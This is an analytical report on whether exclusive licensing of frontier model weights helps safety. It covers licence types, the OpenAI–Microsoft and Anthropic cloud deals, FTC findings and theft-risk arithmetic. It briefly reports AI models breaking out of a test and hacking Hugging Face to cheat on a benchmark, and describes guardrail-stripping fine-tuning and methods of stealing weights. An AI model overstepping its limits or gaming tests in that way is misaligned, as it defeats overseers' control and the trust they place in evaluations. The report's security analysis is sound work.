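# Whether exclusive licensing of frontier model weights helps or harms safety

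## What is an exclusive licence to a model's weights?

An exclusive licence to a model's weights is an agreement between the company that trained an AI model (the developer) and one other company (the partner, usually a cloud provider). The developer promises that no third company will receive the weights or the right to use them. Weights are the numbers a model learns in training, and whoever holds them can run and alter the model without the developer's help. A developer could instead keep the weights to itself, license them to several companies, or publish them for anyone to download. People disagree about whether exclusive licensing of frontier models, the most capable of their day, makes the public safer.

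The argument for exclusive licensing is that it lets the developer keep more control over the weights. A developer can vet one company, bind it by contract and check on it, but can't do this with strangers. Each extra copy of the weights is also another that could be stolen. Publishing the weights gives up the most control, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) calls it irreversible. NTIA's *Restrict the Availability of Model Weights For Dual-Use Foundation Models*, part of a 2024 report by a US Commerce Department agency, records two further arguments for restricting weights, which are that restriction may raise the barrier to designing biological weapons and may deny rival states a model to build on. On this view, a single trusted partner gives the developer the money and computers it needs with the least loss of control.

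Critics answer that the one outside company able to examine the model closely also profits from selling it. That company has paid for its access and wants new models in its products early, and a developer that depends on its money may find it hard to refuse. NTIA also records the objection that restricting weights slows outside research on safety, security and bias. Henderson and Lemley (2024), in *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions*, add that some providers of closed models have used their terms of use to intimidate researchers looking for vulnerabilities. These last two objections apply equally to a developer that shares its weights with nobody, so they count against exclusivity only where the alternative is wider sharing.

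### What a holder of weights can do

A model's weights are numbers, often billions of them, stored in one or more files. Separate software reads the files and does the arithmetic that turns a user's request into a response. Henderson and Lemley note that a competent engineer can usually rewrite that software without much trouble. Someone who copies the files therefore still needs suitable computers, but nothing more from the developer.

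Most customers use a model through an API, sending inputs over the internet and receiving outputs without getting a copy of the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (Toh and Jain, 2026) lists what a developer can do while it hosts the model. It can monitor use, limit the rate of requests, spot anomalies, investigate abuse, revoke an account, update the safeguards or withdraw the model. The developer loses all these powers over a copy that someone else has downloaded. The new holder can run the model unobserved, retrain it for another purpose, connect it to tools that act in the world, and remove its safeguards, often cheaply.

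API access is not fully secure either. Henderson and Lemley cite research in which spending less than a dollar on OpenAI's customisation service produced a version of ChatGPT with no guardrails. They also describe how Stanford researchers used ChatGPT's answers to help train Alpaca, a small model with similar output. But with API access, a developer can in principle see such an attack on its own servers and close the account, though Henderson and Lemley found it unclear how much monitoring developers did.

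A licensed partner falls somewhere between a customer and an anonymous person who downloads the weights. The developer gives up some or all of its technical control in exchange for promises from an identifiable company with assets and a reputation to lose.

### Exclusive, sole and non-exclusive licences

A licence is a permission. In the usual technology licence, as The Brussels Times' *EU overhauls tech licensing rules, reshaping competition limits* (2026) describes it, a company that owns rights such as patents, design rights or software copyright authorises another company to use them. Lawyers distinguish three grants:

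- Under an **exclusive** licence in the strict sense, only the licensee may use the technology. Even the owner must stop.
- Under a **sole** licence, the owner appoints one licensee and no others, but carries on using the technology itself.
- Under a **non-exclusive** licence, the owner may grant the same rights to as many others as it likes.

AI companies use "exclusive" loosely. When OpenAI licensed its language model GPT-3 exclusively to Microsoft in 2020, it kept selling API access to the model, so a strict lawyer might have called the licence "sole". The looser usage is now standard, and in this report an exclusive licence lets the developer keep using the model itself unless the text says otherwise.

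The parties can also narrow the grant. A field-of-use limit makes the licence exclusive only for certain uses, such as medical products. A territorial limit confines it to certain countries, and a time limit ends it after some years or once a newer model appears. These limits were developed for factories and patents, and they suit weights less well. A field-of-use limit restrains what the partner does with the weights, but a partner licensed to draft medical notes would still be able to write malicious code with them. Time limits have a similar weakness, because when one expires, the developer has to trust that the partner has deleted every copy.

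Competition law limits these arrangements. In the European Union, revised rules on which technology licences are exempt from the ban on anti-competitive agreements came into force on 1 May 2026, according to the European Commission's *Technology licensing agreements* (2026).

### The ladder of access

Exclusivity determines how many companies get access to a model, but not how much access each gets. An "exclusive" licence can allow anything from reselling API access to rebuilding the model. Toh and Jain summarise an earlier scale by the researcher Irene Solaiman, which runs from fully closed models through staged release, hosted access and API access to downloadable weights and full openness. In their summary, the scale has no separate step for a private handover to one company. The ladder below adds steps for the kinds of access that partners have.

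| Arrangement | Who runs the model | What the other party can do | What the developer can still do alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| API access | Developer | Send inputs and read outputs | Monitor, update, cut off users, withdraw the model |
| Developer hosts on a partner's machines | Developer | Maintain the hardware, and switch it off | The same, while the partner keeps the machines running and respects the separation |
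| Partner hosts | Partner | Run the model for its own customers | Withhold newer models; for monitoring, rely on the partner |
| Licence to modify | Partner | Also retrain the model and build new versions from it | Withhold newer models, or go to court |
| Publication | Anyone | Anything the weights allow | Nothing, for copies already downloaded |

A customer may see the same model and the same bill whether the developer or its partner hosts the model. Anthropic sells its Claude models through Amazon's cloud business, AWS, in both ways. Anthropic's *Introducing the Claude Platform on AWS* describes a service that Anthropic operates itself. AWS handles login and billing, and the customer's data leaves the AWS boundary. On Amazon Bedrock, AWS runs the service and processes the data. It deploys each developer's models in dedicated accounts that the developer cannot enter, according to AWS's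 *Does Amazon Bedrock share input and output data with model providers*, so Anthropic cannot directly see how people use its models there.

With every earlier model on Bedrock, customers' data had stayed inside AWS. In June 2026 Anthropic tried to change that for its strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5. Customers who wanted either model on Bedrock had to accept a setting that sent their prompts and the model's outputs to Anthropic, which could keep them for up to 30 days, according to the version of AWS's *Data retention* then in force. InfoQ's *Claude Fable 5 on Bedrock Requires Sharing Inference Data with Anthropic* (2026) reported that the terms included human review and that customers had no alternative setting.

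By November, a new version of AWS's *Data retention* described a different rule for Fable 5 and its successors. AWS keeps the data for up to 30 days and its staff may review it, but Anthropic receives none of it. AWS presents human review as a condition that some developers set for access to their models. Some customers can qualify for an exemption under which nobody retains the data. Monitoring for misuse had therefore passed from the developer to the host within about five months. The documents show that once a partner hosts a model, the two companies have to negotiate who does the monitoring, and the developer may end up requiring a check that it cannot carry out itself. They do not describe how much AWS reviews or how well.

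Open weights are the least exclusive arrangement and leave nothing to negotiate. In a July 2026 statement, Anthropic said that open weights are very difficult to guard or monitor and that nobody can withdraw them after release. Anthropic sells closed models and so has an obvious interest in this argument, but in the same statement it opposed a ban and conceded that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition, at least for some uses.

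### What protects the weights in law

A technology licence usually depends on the licensor owning what it licenses. It is doubtful that a licensor owns a model's weights, and that doubt affects how much an exclusive licence can achieve.

Copyright protects ordinary software, but Henderson and Lemley think it probably does not cover model weights, for two reasons. First, US copyright requires a human author. The Copyright Office asks whether a person exercised "creative control" over a work and "actually formed" its expressive elements. A developer's staff choose the data and the training method, but an automated and partly random process sets the individual weights. Second, the Copyright Act excludes any "procedure, process, system, method of operation", and weights look very much like a procedure for turning inputs into outputs.

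The best counter-argument is an analogy to object code, the ones and zeros that a computer executes. No human reads object code either, yet copying it wholesale infringes copyright. Henderson and Lemley reply that a compiler derives object code from a text that a programmer wrote, whereas nobody writes weights. A developer could instead claim the weights as a compilation of its training data, but it seldom owns that data. It would also be adopting the argument of authors and publishers now suing AI companies, who say that the models contain copies of their work. These are predictions about what US courts would do. When Henderson and Lemley wrote, they knew of no developer that had gone to court to enforce its rules on responsible use.

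*Shadow Derivatives*, a 2026 essay in the online edition of the Texas Law Review, also places weights outside copyright. It finds patents a poor fit because a model's learning is opaque and cumulative and often continues through use. The European Union has a separate right in databases. Wolters Kluwer's *Are AI models’ weights protected databases?* questions whether weights have the "systematic or methodical arrangement" the right requires, but notes that more recent case law defines databases more broadly.

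A Chinese court has gone further than any of these. National Law Review's *Beijing Intellectual Property Court* (2025) reports that on 31 March 2025 the court upheld a judgment for Douyin, TikTok's Chinese sister app, against the company behind a rival app. Both apps turned users' photos and videos into animated characters, and the judges found that the two models had nearly identical structures and parameters. They refused copyright protection but held that the copying was unfair competition, because Douyin had invested heavily in the model and gained a market advantage from it. The ruling gives a developer in China a claim against a company with which it has no contract. But the case concerned a visual effect and a commercial rival, and a similar judgment would do little against a criminal group or a foreign intelligence service.

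The remaining protections are secrecy and contract. Chambers' *AI & Intellectual Property 2026* (2026), a guide for practising lawyers, puts weights under trade secrets. Mondaq's *Understanding AI Distillation in the Trade Secret Context* explains that US law defines a trade secret as information that has economic value because others do not know it and cannot readily find it out, and that its owner has taken reasonable measures to keep secret. A developer has a claim against someone who steals weights that meet this test, but not against a rival that gets similar results independently or by lawful reverse engineering. The protection weakens as more parties hold the weights, because each must guard them as the developer does, and it ends once the weights are public. Copies are also hard to remove in practice. In 2023 Meta sent copyright takedown notices against unofficial copies of its Llama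 model, then gave up as the copies multiplied and recipients began to contest the notices.

A contract binds only those who agreed to it. The partner can therefore hold the developer to its promise of exclusivity, but may have no claim of its own against a third company that obtains the weights some other way. Henderson and Lemley aim most of their criticism at mass-market terms that users never negotiate. An exclusive licence between two large companies is less open to challenge because the partner clearly consented, but it probably shares one weakness with those terms, which is that some US courts refuse to enforce a promise not to copy something that copyright doesn't protect. *Shadow Derivatives* also urges courts to look harder at contracts that create exclusive control where copyright law does not.

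Weights are protected mostly by secrecy, whereas an inventor has to publish an invention to patent it. The patent holder can then stop anyone else from using the invention for about twenty years, even someone who invented it independently. Publishing the invention doesn't weaken this legal control, and neither does licensing it to ten companies instead of one. The choice between an exclusive and a non-exclusive patent licence is therefore mainly about money and competition. With weights, the choice also affects security because each additional holder could lose the secret, so lessons from patent history need adjusting.

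### Four baselines

Whether exclusivity helps depends on what the developer would have done otherwise, so the comparison needs fixed points:

- **Developer only:** no other company has its own copy of the weights or the right to run them.
- **One partner:** the exclusive licence.
- **Several partners:** non-exclusive licences to a limited number of chosen companies.
- **Open weights:** anyone can download the model.

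Suppose a developer licenses its newest model to one cloud company, which will host it. Two organisations now hold the weights. If the developer had signed with three cloud companies, four organisations would hold them, and if it had published the weights, nobody could count the holders. The exclusive licence looks protective compared with either alternative. But if the developer would otherwise have kept the model to itself, the same contract, with the same security at the partner, raises the number of holders from one to two.

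The developer-only baseline also often involves another company, because few developers own all the data centres they use, and one that rents already keeps its weights on someone else's hardware. For such a developer, the realistic alternative to an exclusive licence is a hosting company that maintains the machines but has no right to run the model. The risk added by the licence is the difference in risk between that host and a partner that controls its own copy.

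## Who holds frontier weights today, and on what terms?

Microsoft held the best-documented exclusive licence to frontier models, OpenAI's, until 27 April 2026. OpenAI now also offers its models through Amazon's cloud and, to selected customers, through Google's. Microsoft keeps its rights until 2032. Anthropic sells its Claude models through the same three companies.

A cloud company can sell access to a model without holding its weights, because the model can run on someone else's machines. It can also have the weights on its own machines without any right to use them. Companies usually announce what customers can buy but keep the contracts secret, so public information may not settle who holds the weights.

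### Microsoft's exclusive years

Microsoft first invested in OpenAI in July 2019, and OpenAI agreed to make it "our exclusive cloud provider". *Partnerships Between Cloud Service Providers and AI Developers* (2025), a US Federal Trade Commission staff report, quotes the announcement. Under this agreement, OpenAI would rent computers from Azure, Microsoft's cloud business, but this did not by itself entitle Microsoft to use OpenAI's models.

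In September 2020 Microsoft announced that it would "exclusively license GPT-3", OpenAI's newest language model, for its own products. OpenAI (2020) announced the same deal without the word "exclusive" and assured customers that their API access would continue as before. Neither company described what Microsoft would receive. OpenAI was already giving others API access, so the exclusive licence must have covered something more, presumably the model itself.

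OpenAI had trained GPT-3 on a supercomputer in Azure and ran its API there too. Microsoft was therefore already hosting the weights before it licensed them, as a cloud provider does for a developer without its own data centres. The licence changed what Microsoft could do with the files on its machines. It added no new location where the weights could be stolen, though it probably gave more Microsoft staff a reason to open the files.

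The companies extended the partnership in January 2023, and Microsoft said that Azure would power all of OpenAI's research, products and API services. The scope of the licence became clearer that November, in the days after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. Satya Nadella, Microsoft's chief executive, told an interviewer that if OpenAI disappeared, "we have all of the rights to continue the innovation". He added that Microsoft could continue the joint work alone as well as serve the existing product. On the ladder of access, that is a licence to modify. Nadella had good reason to reassure customers that week, so his remark is weaker evidence than a contract clause, but the terms the companies published later are consistent with it.

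In January 2025, Microsoft replaced its exclusive claim on OpenAI's new computing capacity with a right of first refusal, so OpenAI had to offer Microsoft the business before taking it elsewhere (Microsoft, 2025). Microsoft also let OpenAI build its own capacity, mainly for research and training. The licence stayed in place, and OpenAI's API still had to run only on Azure.

Training a model in a data centre leaves a copy of its weights there, so OpenAI's newest weights could now be stored outside Azure while Microsoft's licence remained exclusive. OpenAI also arranged in the summer of 2025 to run its services on Google's cloud, according to the analyst firm Directions on Microsoft (2026). A machine can't run a model without loading its weights, so OpenAI's weights were probably on the hardware of a direct rival that had no licence to them. The partners gave up the promise about computers,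 which had limited how many companies' data centres held the weights, before they ended the licence's exclusivity, which limited who could use the models.

### What the October 2025 terms cover

A new agreement in October 2025 produced the clearest public statement about weights. OpenAI (2025) divided the intellectual property that Microsoft can use into two parts:

- **Models and products.** Microsoft's rights run through 2032 and cover even models built after artificial general intelligence (AGI), subject to "appropriate safety guardrails".
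- **Research.** This means the confidential methods that OpenAI uses to develop models. Microsoft's rights end in 2030, or earlier if an expert panel confirms that OpenAI has reached AGI.

OpenAI then listed what does not count as research, including model architecture, model weights, and the code for running and fine-tuning a model. Microsoft keeps its rights to all of these. A company with the weights, architecture and fine-tuning code can run a model and build new versions of it without the developer's help.

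The research part includes models that OpenAI intends only for research or internal use, so Microsoft had rights, for the shorter period, to models that OpenAI had no plans to release. OpenAI did not say whether Microsoft's staff receive such models. If they do, this may be the most sensitive part of the licence, because developers sometimes keep a model in-house out of concern that it is too dangerous to release.

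The exclusivity also had exceptions. OpenAI could now use any cloud to sell non-API products and to give US national security customers API access. It could also publish the weights of models that met "requisite capability criteria", which the announcement left undefined. That last permission implies that the contract limited which weights OpenAI could publish. If so, the exclusive licence also restricted open release, for commercial reasons that may have had nothing to do with safety.

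### How the exclusivity ended

In February 2026, Amazon announced plans to invest in OpenAI. According to Directions on Microsoft, the deal would make AWS the exclusive outside distributor of OpenAI Frontier, a platform for companies that manage teams of AI agents. Microsoft hinted at a dispute but took no legal action.

On 27 February OpenAI (2026) and Microsoft said in a joint statement that Microsoft's licence was still exclusive. They based this on Azure remaining the only cloud for stateless access to OpenAI's models, which means access through an API that keeps no memory of earlier requests. Azure would also host any stateless requests that came from Amazon's collaboration with OpenAI. Amazon could therefore, in principle, have sold stateless access to an OpenAI model without needing to hold its weights, because Microsoft would have run the requests.

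Two months later the companies amended the agreement. Under the terms that OpenAI (2026) published on 27 April, Microsoft's licence to models and products still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. OpenAI can sell all its products on any cloud, but they still ship first on Azure unless Microsoft cannot support what they need and chooses not to.

The end of exclusivity did not limit Microsoft's own use of the models. eWeek's *Nadella Says Microsoft Will 'Exploit' Its New OpenAI Deal* reported that Nadella told investors Microsoft had access to OpenAI's frontier models through 2032 and planned to "fully exploit it". The published terms do not mention the research rights, so it is unclear whether Microsoft can still claim models that OpenAI keeps in-house.

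OpenAI has gone from one partner to several, and the first partner has kept its rights. OpenAI and that partner both cited flexibility and predictability as reasons for the change, and neither mentioned the security of the weights. The timing of the change is poor evidence that either company had come to see non-exclusive licensing as safer or less safe.

### OpenAI on Amazon's and Google's clouds

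On 28 April, the day after the amendment, OpenAI (2026) put its models on Amazon Bedrock in a limited preview. They became generally available in June, and OpenAI says this included GovCloud, the AWS regions for US government work. Amazon (2026) lists later additions, including the GPT-5.6 family in July and GPT-6 Astra, then OpenAI's most capable model, on 8 September.

Amazon runs these models on Bedrock's own systems, so copies of the weights must be on Amazon's machines, which is a real change from the February arrangement. In their announcements, neither Amazon nor OpenAI said whether Amazon may retrain the models, build them into its own products on special terms, or keep anything when the contract ends. On the public evidence, Amazon belongs on the "partner hosts" step of the ladder, below Microsoft on the "licence to modify" step.

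Amazon's terms for two cybersecurity offerings show that one can infer little about safeguards from the number of partners. Since August, eligible customers have been able to use GPT-5.6 Cyber, a model that OpenAI trained for security work, and a version of GPT-5.6 Sol with safeguards adjusted for defenders. Customers enrol through OpenAI or AWS. Amazon says both offerings are designed so that "no one can access customer prompts or outputs", and customers need not share data with OpenAI. If so, the companies vet customers before granting access, and no employee reads what they do afterwards, though automated filters may still run. Amazon applies nearly opposite rules to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on the same platform, where AWS staff may review prompts.

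Then, on 21 October, OpenAI and Google announced a deal that would put OpenAI's models on all three major US clouds, according to Fried (2026), *OpenAI brings its frontier models to rival Google Cloud*. Access began as a private preview for selected businesses, with Google's cloud processing the requests, according to Pogorelec (2026), *Google opens its cloud to rival OpenAI*. OpenAI planned a general release "in the coming weeks". The entries for 6 to 23 November in Google Cloud's *Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform release notes* (2026) include no such release.

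The weights are therefore presumably on Google's hardware, but it is unclear who can access them. Digital Matters' *OpenAI on Google Cloud Enters Private Preview as Anthropic-Run Claude Goes GA* (2026) notes that the models run on dedicated infrastructure and that neither company has said who operates the service day to day. Google has also promised Confidential Compute, which keeps data encrypted in memory during processing, but had not yet introduced it when the preview began. Google lists it among its protections for customers' data. It could in principle also stop Google's staff from reading OpenAI's weights, which would make hosting by a rival much less risky.

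### Claude on three clouds

By late 2023, Amazon and Google had invested in Anthropic, which has sold Claude through both companies' clouds. Anthropic is therefore the nearest real example of the several-partners baseline from the period when OpenAI had one partner. But "available on three clouds" covers several different arrangements.

Amazon offers Claude through Bedrock, which AWS runs, and Claude Platform on AWS, which Anthropic runs. Besides determining where data goes, the operator manages the rate limits, according to AWS's comparison of the two services. New features reach Claude Platform on AWS on the same day as Anthropic's direct API, but reach Bedrock when AWS has integrated them. A safeguard that depended on a new feature could presumably face the same delay on Bedrock. AWS also says that customers of Claude Platform on AWS accept Anthropic's usage policy and commercial terms.

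Anthropic's platform, however, falls outside AWS's standard compliance programmes. AWS directs customers to Bedrock if they need certifications such as FedRAMP High, a US government standard for cloud services that handle sensitive data. Some of the customers with the strictest security requirements therefore have to use Bedrock, which Anthropic cannot monitor. These customers may well be among the least likely to misuse a model, but they are attractive targets for anyone who wants to misuse one through a stolen account.

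Anthropic's *Claude on Google Cloud* describes a similar pair of services on Google's platform, one managed by Anthropic and the other by Google. Digital Matters reports that Anthropic made its version generally available on 22 October 2026, with Google handling billing and Anthropic handling the data.

Anthropic tells customers that Google sets the retirement dates for old models in the version that Google runs, and that these dates can differ from Anthropic's own. Google therefore controls at least the routine timetable for withdrawing a model. The contract may let Anthropic pull a dangerous model at short notice, but no public document confirms this.

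Google gives the developer a larger role in monitoring these models than Amazon does. For all versions of Claude Mythos and Claude Fable, Google Cloud states that both Google and the model's provider use automated tools to search logged prompts and responses for abuse. Google's employees may then assess flagged prompts and suspend a customer who keeps breaking the rules. On Bedrock, under the rule AWS described in November, Anthropic receives none of this data, so it can't watch for misuse of Fable there.

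There is little evidence about the third cloud, Microsoft, which offers Claude through Foundry, its platform for AI models. In its documentation, Microsoft refers customers to Anthropic for questions about data storage and screening for harmful content, which suggests that Anthropic handles both. If Anthropic also runs the models, Microsoft mainly sells access to them and may not hold the weights.

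At least three organisations can run Claude for customers: Anthropic, Amazon and Google. Several others may have Claude's weights on their hardware because Anthropic rents computers from them.

### Apple and Los Alamos

Some copies go to organisations that use a model without reselling access to it. In January 2026 Apple and Google announced a multi-year agreement under which Apple would build the next generation of its models on Google's Gemini models. Apple said its AI features would keep running on its devices and on its servers, which it calls Private Cloud Compute. If models derived from Gemini run there, Apple must hold weights of some kind, though perhaps those of smaller or heavily altered versions. The companies didn't say which, and they didn't describe the deal as exclusive. Google sells access to Gemini to anyone, so at most part of the arrangement could be exclusive to Apple.

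In the other case, which involves a government, OpenAI announced in January 2025 that it and Microsoft would deploy one of OpenAI's reasoning models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos National Laboratory in New Mexico. Scientists at Los Alamos and at two other US nuclear weapons laboratories, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia, would share it. This put a frontier model on a government machine while Microsoft's licence was still exclusive. Microsoft took part, so the companies evidently thought the licence allowed the deployment, perhaps because a laboratory that uses a model for its own research does not compete with Azure.

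The Los Alamos copy also shows that the number of holders is an incomplete measure of risk. A weapons laboratory probably guards its computers better than most companies do, so this extra copy may have added less risk of theft than an ordinary commercial one would have. But it is used for national security work, which some people would consider a risk in itself.

### The arrangements side by side

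"Undisclosed" in this table means that the companies' announcements and documentation leave the point open.

| Developer | Partner | Rights | Exclusive? | Dates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Use GPT-3 in its own products | Yes, though OpenAI kept its API | From September 2020 |
| OpenAI | Microsoft | Use models and products, including weights and architecture; research methods for a shorter time | Yes, with exceptions | October 2025 to April 2026 |
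| OpenAI | Microsoft | Use models and products; research rights undisclosed | No, but products normally ship first on Azure | April 2026 to 2032 |
| OpenAI | Amazon | Host models on Bedrock; right to alter them undisclosed | No | Preview April 2026, general release June 2026 |
| OpenAI | Google | Process requests to the models; operator and right to alter them undisclosed | No | Private preview from October 2026 |
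| OpenAI | Los Alamos | Run a reasoning model on a laboratory supercomputer | No | Announced January 2025 |
| Anthropic | Amazon | Host Claude on Bedrock; bill for a service that Anthropic runs | No | Collaboration announced September 2023 |
| Anthropic | Google | Host Claude; bill for a service that Anthropic runs | No | Anthropic-run service from October 2026 |
| Anthropic | Microsoft | Sell Claude through Foundry; operator unclear | No | From November 2025 |
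| Google | Apple | Build Apple's models on Gemini; form of the weights undisclosed | Undisclosed | Announced January 2026 |

### What FTC staff found in the contracts

Regulators have seen some of what the companies keep secret. In January 2024 the FTC ordered Microsoft, OpenAI, Amazon, Anthropic and Google's parent, Alphabet, to supply information about three partnerships: Microsoft's with OpenAI, and Amazon's and Google's with Anthropic. FTC staff published their findings a year later.

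Staff found that some agreements gave the cloud company exclusive or preferential treatment. Others required parity, meaning the cloud company gets the developer's models on terms as good as those given to other clouds or to the developer's own service. One cloud company's "core ask" was to receive models and updates at the same time as everyone else, and it also sought equal features, prices and marketing. More than one agreement limited the developer's freedom to share the benefits of the partnership with other companies.

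In at least one partnership, a parity clause in effect barred the developer from releasing a new model through its own API before launching it on the partner's cloud, and from keeping substantially better models for its direct customers. Such a clause may matter more for safety than exclusivity does. A cautious developer might want to run a new model only on its own servers for a few months, where it can watch for misuse and change the safeguards quickly, before letting a partner host it. Under a parity clause, it would have to launch in both places at once or hold back its own release. A developer with parity clauses in contracts with three partners would face the same constraint as one with a single exclusive partner.

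FTC staff found that several partnerships let the cloud company see the developer's core assets, which staff said include models, training methods and source code. In some cases the cloud company could test or commercialise them. One cloud company regarded its partnership as a "bridge" until its own model became competitive. At least one could obtain the outputs of its partner's models and planned to train its own models on them.

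At least one partnership also provided for exchanges of employees, some of whom could spend most of their working time with the other company. One respondent called these employees "the primary vehicle" for passing on information about technology. A partner can therefore learn a great deal about how to build a frontier model without copying any weights. Securing the weight files does not prevent an engineer from using that knowledge to produce similar weights.

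The public version of the study does not let readers compare the access Microsoft received as OpenAI's only cloud partner at the time with the access Amazon and Google received as Anthropic's two. If Microsoft's access had been much deeper, that would suggest that a sole partner can demand more from a developer. Staff combined or anonymised confidential information and blacked out many passages, and most of the findings concern "at least one" partnership without naming it.

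The findings are also ageing, because the companies supplied information only up to September 2024, before OpenAI and Microsoft rewrote their agreement in 2025 and again in 2026. Staff wrote on their own behalf, not the Commission's, and took no position on whether anyone had broken the law. All three partnerships were between a developer and a cloud company that had invested billions of dollars in it, so the findings may not apply to a licensee with no such stake, such as Apple in its agreement with Google.

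## Do fewer holders make theft less likely?

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* recorded no publicly confirmed theft of a closed model's weights as of December 2025, and none seems to have come to light since. The security argument for exclusive licensing therefore rests mostly on reasoning about how a theft would happen. All else equal, fewer holders make theft less likely. But one careless partner can add more risk than several careful ones, and a single partner may keep copies of the weights in many data centres.

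### Leaks and near misses

The lack of publicly known thefts of frontier weights is only mildly reassuring. For *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), RAND, a US research organisation, interviewed more than 30 experts in security and AI. Many of the national security experts said the vast majority of attacks they knew of by well-resourced states had never become public. The record is also short. If ten companies had each held frontier weights for three years at a 5% yearly risk of theft, there would be about a one in five chance of seeing no thefts.

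RAND counts one clear case in which a leading model leaked and could not be recovered, and a second that is debatable. It cites news reports about Meta's LLaMA in 2023 and a Mistral model in early 2024. Meta had sent LLaMA to researchers who applied for it, and within about a week a copy was on a public forum. Mistral's chief executive blamed an employee of an early customer. Both leaks seem to have started with someone who had received the weights legitimately. They are the best evidence that extra holders add risk, but they are weaker evidence about a licence to one large cloud company, which a developer can vet far more closely than Meta could vet its many applicants.

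Other incidents involved trade secrets or unauthorised access rather than stolen weights. US prosecutors won the conviction of a former Google engineer for stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets for China's benefit (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, *AI Security Priorities*, 2026). In 2026 a group reportedly gained unauthorised use of Anthropic's restricted Mythos model, helped by one member's contract work and a breach at a supplier (techyes, *Anthropic claude mythos breach humiliation*, citing Bloomberg). The intruder may also be an AI model. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that two of its own models had broken out of a test and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face to cheat on a benchmark (SiliconANGLE, *OpenAI says its own AI models broke out of testing*, 2026).

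### What an extra holder adds

RAND lists 38 ways to steal weights, most of which attackers have already used against other targets. They include bribing or blackmailing staff, getting a spy hired, entering a building without permission, tampering with equipment before delivery, and hacking. Several become easier when a second company holds the weights, because it has its own employees, buildings and suppliers that attackers can target. Its copy may also be less secure than the developer's.

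A defence against one of these methods often does nothing against another. Excellent network security won't stop an employee who has legitimate access to the files and wants to sell them. The developer's own security doesn't help if a thief finds a less protected copy elsewhere. In a well-known nuclear case, A. Q. Khan took uranium centrifuge designs while working for a subcontractor.

A partner can also lower the risk of theft if its machines are more secure than the ones they replace. RAND notes that organisations gain a variety of protections by using modern cloud providers. A small developer that moves its only copies from its own servers to a large cloud company may well be safer, even though another company now has custody of them. The security argument for having few holders therefore applies more clearly when a partner adds copies than when it takes over existing ones.

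### The arithmetic

Suppose that holder number *i* has a probability pᵢ of losing the weights to a thief within a year. It keeps them safe with probability 1 − pᵢ. If the risks are independent, the chance that every holder keeps them safe is the product of these numbers, and the chance of at least one theft is

If thefts from different holders are independent, the probability that the weights are stolen from at least one of n holders is P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ), where pᵢ is the probability of theft from holder i.

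The percentages below are invented, because nobody knows the real ones. The last column assumes that the yearly risks stay constant and that each year is independent of the others.

| Who holds the weights | Chance of theft in one year | Chance within three years |
|---|---|---|
| Developer alone, at 2% a year | 2.0% | 5.9% |
| Developer and one partner at 3% | 4.9% | 14.1% |
| Developer and three partners at 3% each | 10.6% | 28.4% |
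| Developer and one careless partner at 15% | 16.7% | 42.2% |

If the partners are equally careful, an exclusive licence carries less than half the yearly theft risk of licensing to three partners, but more than twice the risk of keeping the weights in-house.

A developer whose only partner is careless runs a higher risk than a developer with five careful partners, whose combined risk is 15.8%. An outsider can learn from a promise of exclusivity how many companies have the weights, but not which row of the table applies. Developers choose exclusive partners largely for their money and computers, which don't guarantee good security.

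Hosting companies differ in how secure they are. In November 2026, OpenRouter, which passes customers' requests to many hosting companies, dropped three of them after researchers found that attackers had been stealing prompts there for months, according to The Hacker News' *OpenRouter Drops 3 Providers After Researchers Catch Months of Prompt Theft* (2026). Prompts are easier to steal than weights, so this case doesn't show how often weights are stolen. But an attacker who can read a host's traffic unnoticed for months also has time to look for other things to steal, including weights.

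Exclusivity might also improve the partner's security, because a developer with one partner can focus all its inspection effort there. If dividing that effort among three partners raised each one's risk from 3% to 4%, the total risk with three partners would rise from 10.6% to 13.3%. This is a reasonable argument for exclusivity if the developer inspects its partner and can insist on fixes.

### When holders share weaknesses

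The holders' risks are not really independent, because large companies buy similar chips, run much of the same software and sometimes hire the same contractors. RAND explains that well-resourced attackers invest in finding flaws in widely used software because they can use one flaw against many targets. OpenSSL, which protects a large share of internet connections, had 21 publicly reported high-severity flaws in nine years.

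If companies share flaws, extra holders add less risk than the simple formula implies, because some of the thefts they would suffer would have happened at another company anyway. Suppose each company's total risk stays the same, but one percentage point of it comes from a flaw that would expose all of them at once. If c is the probability of that shared exposure and qᵢ is each holder's remaining risk, the combined risk is 1 − (1 − c) × ∏(1 − qᵢ). Accounting for the shared flaw lowers the combined risk from 4.9% to 4.0% with one partner, and from 10.6% to 7.8% with three.

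However the risks overlap, the combined risk is at least as high as the riskiest holder's and no higher than the sum of all the holders' risks. That range is 3% to 11% for a developer with three careful partners and 3% to 5% for a developer with one. The exclusive licence still looks safer on most assumptions, but its advantage would disappear if the risks overlapped completely.

These calculations assume that each company's risk is fixed, but connections between companies can raise it. FTC staff found that at least one partnership provided for employee exchanges. An intruder who takes over a visiting engineer's account at the partner might use it to enter the developer's network too, and find newer models that the partner never received. A close relationship with one partner could therefore be riskier than distant relationships with several.

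Attackers also choose their targets. A criminal group that fails to break into a well-defended company can try another, so the weakest holder may attract most of the attempts. A developer that improves its own defences may divert some attacks to its licensing partner.

### Five levels of security

RAND asked which attackers a given set of defences could stop, rather than estimating probabilities, and defined five security levels. Each level includes everything required at the levels below it.

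| Level | Attackers the system should usually stop | Some of the added measures |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and attacks sprayed at everyone | Access logs, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic or moderate efforts | Weights kept only on servers, monitoring of copies |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | Central storage, software that makes copying hard, two independent layers of security |
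| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state agencies | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four independent layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Weights outside production kept on a completely isolated network, eight independent layers |

From SL2 upwards, RAND recommends that a developer centralise all copies of the weights on a limited number of monitored systems, because many other controls depend on it. From SL3, it also recommends cutting the number of people with authorised access. Any licence that gives a partner its own copy works against both recommendations, and each additional licence adds to the problem.

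Some of the experts insisted that weights are insecure unless at most a few dozen people have authorised access, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified. Better software could ease the conflict by letting staff use a model without being able to copy its weights. This would also help at a partner, but a partner with the right to rebuild the model needs to give more of its staff deeper access than one that only runs it.

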